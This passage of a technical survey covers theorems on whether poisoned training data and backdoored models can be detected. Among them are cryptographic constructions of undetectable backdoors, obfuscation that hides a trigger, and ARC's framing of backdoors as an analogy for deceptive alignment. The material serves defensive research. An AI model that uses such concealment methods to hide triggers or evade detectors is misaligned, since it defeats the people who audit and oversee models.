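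The bound grows roughly with the square root of $K$, the number of possible samples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, possible images. With the same overlap and error limit, the detector would need more than $10^{3698}$ training samples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Pichler and colleagues assume a much smaller overlap of 0.001 and still get a bound of $10^{3697}$. Among the datasets they list, only Iris, a small table of flower measurements, has a bound in the tens. If $K$ is infinite, no universal detector of Type 0, 1 or 2 can do better than guessing.

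The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday paradox. In the proof, each clean sample is equally likely to be any of $K$ possibilities. The attacker secretly picks a random list of $\beta K$ of them and draws the poisoned samples only from this list. As long as no item comes up twice, the training set looks exactly like clean data. With a million possibilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the list has 100,000 items, and 400 draws from it have about a 55% chance of containing a repeat. With far fewer draws, a repeat is unlikely, so a detector usually can't tell the poisoned samples from clean data.

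A Type 3 detector has the list, so it can check whether a sample is on it. If all the training data are poisoned, one sample is enough for an error of 0.05. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing what the attacker did.

Passing the bound doesn't guarantee successful detection. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a universal Type 2 detector exists when the training set is large enough, but this guarantee requires far more data than the bound does. In the example with a million possibilities, it requires about 10 trillion samples, even if all of them are poisoned. The true requirement is somewhere between 400 samples and that number.

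### How realistic the worst case is

The clean data in the proof are pure noise, with every combination of pixels equally likely. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of the $10^{7398}$ possible images, and a detector built for photographs doesn't have to handle noise, so the figure for CIFAR-10 greatly overstates what such a detector would need. But the same argument works for a smaller set of images. If clean data were spread evenly over $10^{20}$ different photographs, a universal detector would need about four billion training samples.

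The poison in the proof also wouldn't teach a model to respond to a trigger, because it consists of ordinary clean samples that appear more often than they should. It counts as poison because the definition of the problem only requires the poisoned distribution to differ from the clean one, even if the model is unaffected. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a detector that only has to catch working backdoors.

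A small example from the same paper shows how an attacker can hide a change that affects the model. The clean data are points in a plane, each with one of two labels. The detector projects the points onto a fixed line and tests whether the projected points have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line moves some points and swaps their labels so that the projected distribution stays the same. With half of the 150 samples poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary changed, but the test found nothing unusual. Another detector might have caught the poison, since the attacker designed it to pass this test.

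Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors must be "adversary-aware", meaning they need some assumption about the attack or the data. They state that their theorem doesn't rule out detection in specific situations. They also derive a similar bound for detectors that check a single live input.

### When the two distributions never overlap

The bound does not apply if no sample could come from both clean and poisoned data. A Type 2 detector can then look for a sample that clean data could never contain, and finding one proves poisoning. The detector misses the attack only if no poisoned sample gets into the training set. If each of 1,000 samples has a 1% chance of being poisoned, the probability of a miss is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

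Many real attacks come close to this case. For example, clean data shouldn't contain a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". But a defender rarely knows exactly which samples can't appear in clean data, and must learn this from a limited collection of clean samples. This problem is called out-of-distribution detection.

In learning theory, out-of-distribution detection is learnable if one algorithm, given enough clean samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every allowed pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues prove that it is learnable for whole training sets if and only if a Type 1 detector can do almost as well as a Type 3 detector. With infinitely many possible samples, a universal Type 1 detector is no better than guessing while a Type 3 detector can do well, so out-of-distribution detection can't be learnable for all pairs with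 limited overlap. The equivalence doesn't cover Type 0 detectors, because a finished model may not preserve the evidence in its training set.

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several results showing that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned under certain conditions. They also argue that some of these conditions may not hold in practice, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical settings.

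Whether the task counts as learnable also depends on the guarantee required. Uniform learnability requires a single sample size that is enough for every allowed case, while non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. The non-uniform guarantee is weaker for a defender, who may not know which case applies and so can't tell whether they have enough clean samples.

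### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Other theorems concern attackers who control training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that such an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

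| Models covered | What the detector may examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, however someone trained it | Only its outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | All the weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All the weights and the training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

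A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the task of finding a hidden direction in noisy data when that direction involves only a few coordinates. This task is hard if the planted clique conjecture, a standard assumption that a hidden group in a random network is hard to find, is true.

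The first result covers the most models but assumes the detector has the least access. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing some inputs with triggers doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. But someone who reads the weights might still notice the backdoor, because the construction isn't designed to hide it there.

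In the other two results, the detector has full access, but the networks are very different from modern ones. Their hidden layer has random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors of this kind would survive further training.

The trigger in these two results is one fixed change that works on every input, which is the kind trigger inversion looks for. The theorem rules out an efficient search that finds this trigger in backdoored models more often than it finds something similar in clean ones, because such a search would tell the two apart. So if an efficient search flags 5% of the clean models of this type, it also flags about 5% of the backdoored ones. Lowering the threshold to catch more backdoors raises the false positive rate equally.

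An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily a powerful one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone with the key can change a label with a much smaller alteration than natural adversarial examples generally need. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for the networks with random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently do even better than the attacker, so the backdoor gives its owner little that an ordinary adversarial attack wouldn't.

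### Extensions to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoored and honest networks then have almost the same distribution of weights, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its advantage is at most

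$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

which is 0.1 if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100.

This backdoor is a secret pattern that an attacker could use to change an input considerably while keeping the network's output almost the same. It doesn't produce a target label.

Honestly trained networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find these pairs efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows a pattern that produces such a pair from any input. The important difference is therefore what the trainer knows, and nobody can learn that by examining the weights.

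In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the earlier results to a class of neural networks and language models. Their proof relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this proof must contain obfuscated circuits, and that the method is far from practical.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can reliably tell a backdoored pre-trained convolutional network or vision transformer from a clean copy with random noise added. The proof doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise, but such a test would also flag harmless noisy models. In experiments, three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, did only slightly better than chance at telling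 the backdoored models from the noisy clean ones.

### A game about one live input

These results concern a defender who examines the finished model without being shown a trigger. A defender who watches live inputs has a better chance, because the attacker has to put the trigger in an input to use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input can neutralise small triggers, if the correct answers and the data vary smoothly enough. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger.

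In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study live detection as a game. Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. A random draw from this distribution picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
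4. The defender gets either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw in the second step is essential. Suppose each function outputs 1 on exactly one of a million inputs and 0 on the rest. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that outputs 1 on the trigger, then replace it with one that outputs 1 on a different input. The defender would see a function of the expected kind and a live input on which it outputs 0. An untampered function with a random input almost always looks the same, so the defender could do little better than guess.

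With the random draw, a defender with unlimited computing power can win if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. The highest confidence the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, where the work was done, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

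In the winning strategy, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them and uses it to predict the label of the live input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's label for the live input.

Each sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough to probably miss the altered inputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has about an 18% chance of including an altered one. If it doesn't, the best known learning method mispredicts a random input at most 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the defender's overall failure rate is provably at most about 1.5%.

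If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand instead, this guarantee no longer holds. The attacker can choose 1,000 equally likely inputs on which the class allows every combination of labels, then change the label of one. The labels of the other 999 give no information about its correct label.

Unlike in most real attacks, the trigger in the game comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. A yellow square on a stop sign, for example, may be unlike anything in that distribution. New models trained on ordinary inputs would learn to match the original function on those inputs, but they wouldn't necessarily match it on a stop sign with the square.

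### Learning, hiding and looking inside

The strategy above uses a learning method that can take exponential time. If an efficient method can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use it instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient detection. Christiano and colleagues prove that the reverse isn't true, although their counterexample is artificial.

Some classes of functions can't be defended efficiently against backdoors. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which can express roughly what neural networks can, assuming that one-way functions exist and that a strong form of obfuscation is possible. The attacker changes the circuit's output only on the trigger, then obfuscates the circuit to hide the change. A defender with unlimited time would succeed easily, but an efficient one can hardly do better than guess.

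Decision trees show how a defender can succeed without learning anything. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and stops at a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, and the backdoor changes at most one input in $2^{40}$. If the trigger reaches a leaf after $k$ questions in the original tree and after $k^*$ questions in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. These make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs, so

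$$k + k^* \ge 40$$

At least one of the two paths therefore has 20 or more questions. But a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that deep in a tree of this size. The long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, so the defender only has to count the questions for the live input.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. Similar methods may need more care with other kinds of function. The paper gives the example of a backdoored logical formula in which every step receives a common combination of values even when the trigger is present. Simplifying the formula before checking it exposes a step that is almost never active on random inputs.

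### Attackers with limited options

A common reply to the negative results is that real attackers can't choose an arbitrary distribution or write an arbitrary function into a model. For example, someone who contributes images to a public dataset may control only a few labels, and a detector may rely on that limit. The measured success of detectors in the TrojAI programme is consistent with the theorems because the evaluators also limited the attacks, using known kinds of trigger.

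*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers one such restriction, where the rule for what counts as a trigger can enter the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. It proves that if training on these examples produces a working backdoor, a defender who has equally many inputs, with labels that show which ones are triggers, can also learn the rule. The defender can run the same training procedure, which must have learned the rule from the poisoned examples for the backdoor to work. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way.

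Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy.

The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, many of which they had memorised, but they hadn't learned a rule that worked on new inputs.

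The assumption that the defender has labelled triggers is a strong one, since access to a model's weights doesn't provide them. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as correct labels when a trigger consisted of one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most attempts failed.

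The result also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, alter the weights or control the random numbers used in training. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues involve such control, so the two results don't conflict.

ARC suggests other restrictions for future theorems, such as limiting the attacker's computing power or letting the defender observe training. Observing training might let the defender detect even obfuscated backdoors, since a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor in the circuit example.

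A restriction is more useful if the attacker can't escape it. An attacker who can only submit labelled data can't edit the weights, but an attacker can often choose a larger trigger than a detector expects. It is harder for an attacker to get around Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature.

### Which theorems bear on unseen inputs

The theorems of Pichler and colleagues and the theorems on learning out-of-distribution detection are about generalisation, or how much can be inferred about other inputs from a set of examples. The VC-dimension result of Christiano and colleagues is also about generalisation, because in a rich enough class of functions, the labels of some inputs don't determine the labels of others. These theorems help explain why the training data don't determine which label a large neural network gives an unfamiliar input, but they don't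 predict that label or the network's confidence in it.

The results of Goldwasser and colleagues, their extensions and the obfuscation theorem show that an attacker can know something about a model that others can't find out. This concealment doesn't depend on how ordinary networks respond to strange images. The result for detectors that see only outputs even covers training procedures that produce no adversarial examples. Concealment therefore doesn't explain why a clean sign classifier labels a cat "speed limit", or why a trigger search finds a small patch that controls a clean model.

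Kaneko's theorem connects the two subjects, since it derives a limit on concealment from the model's ability to generalise.
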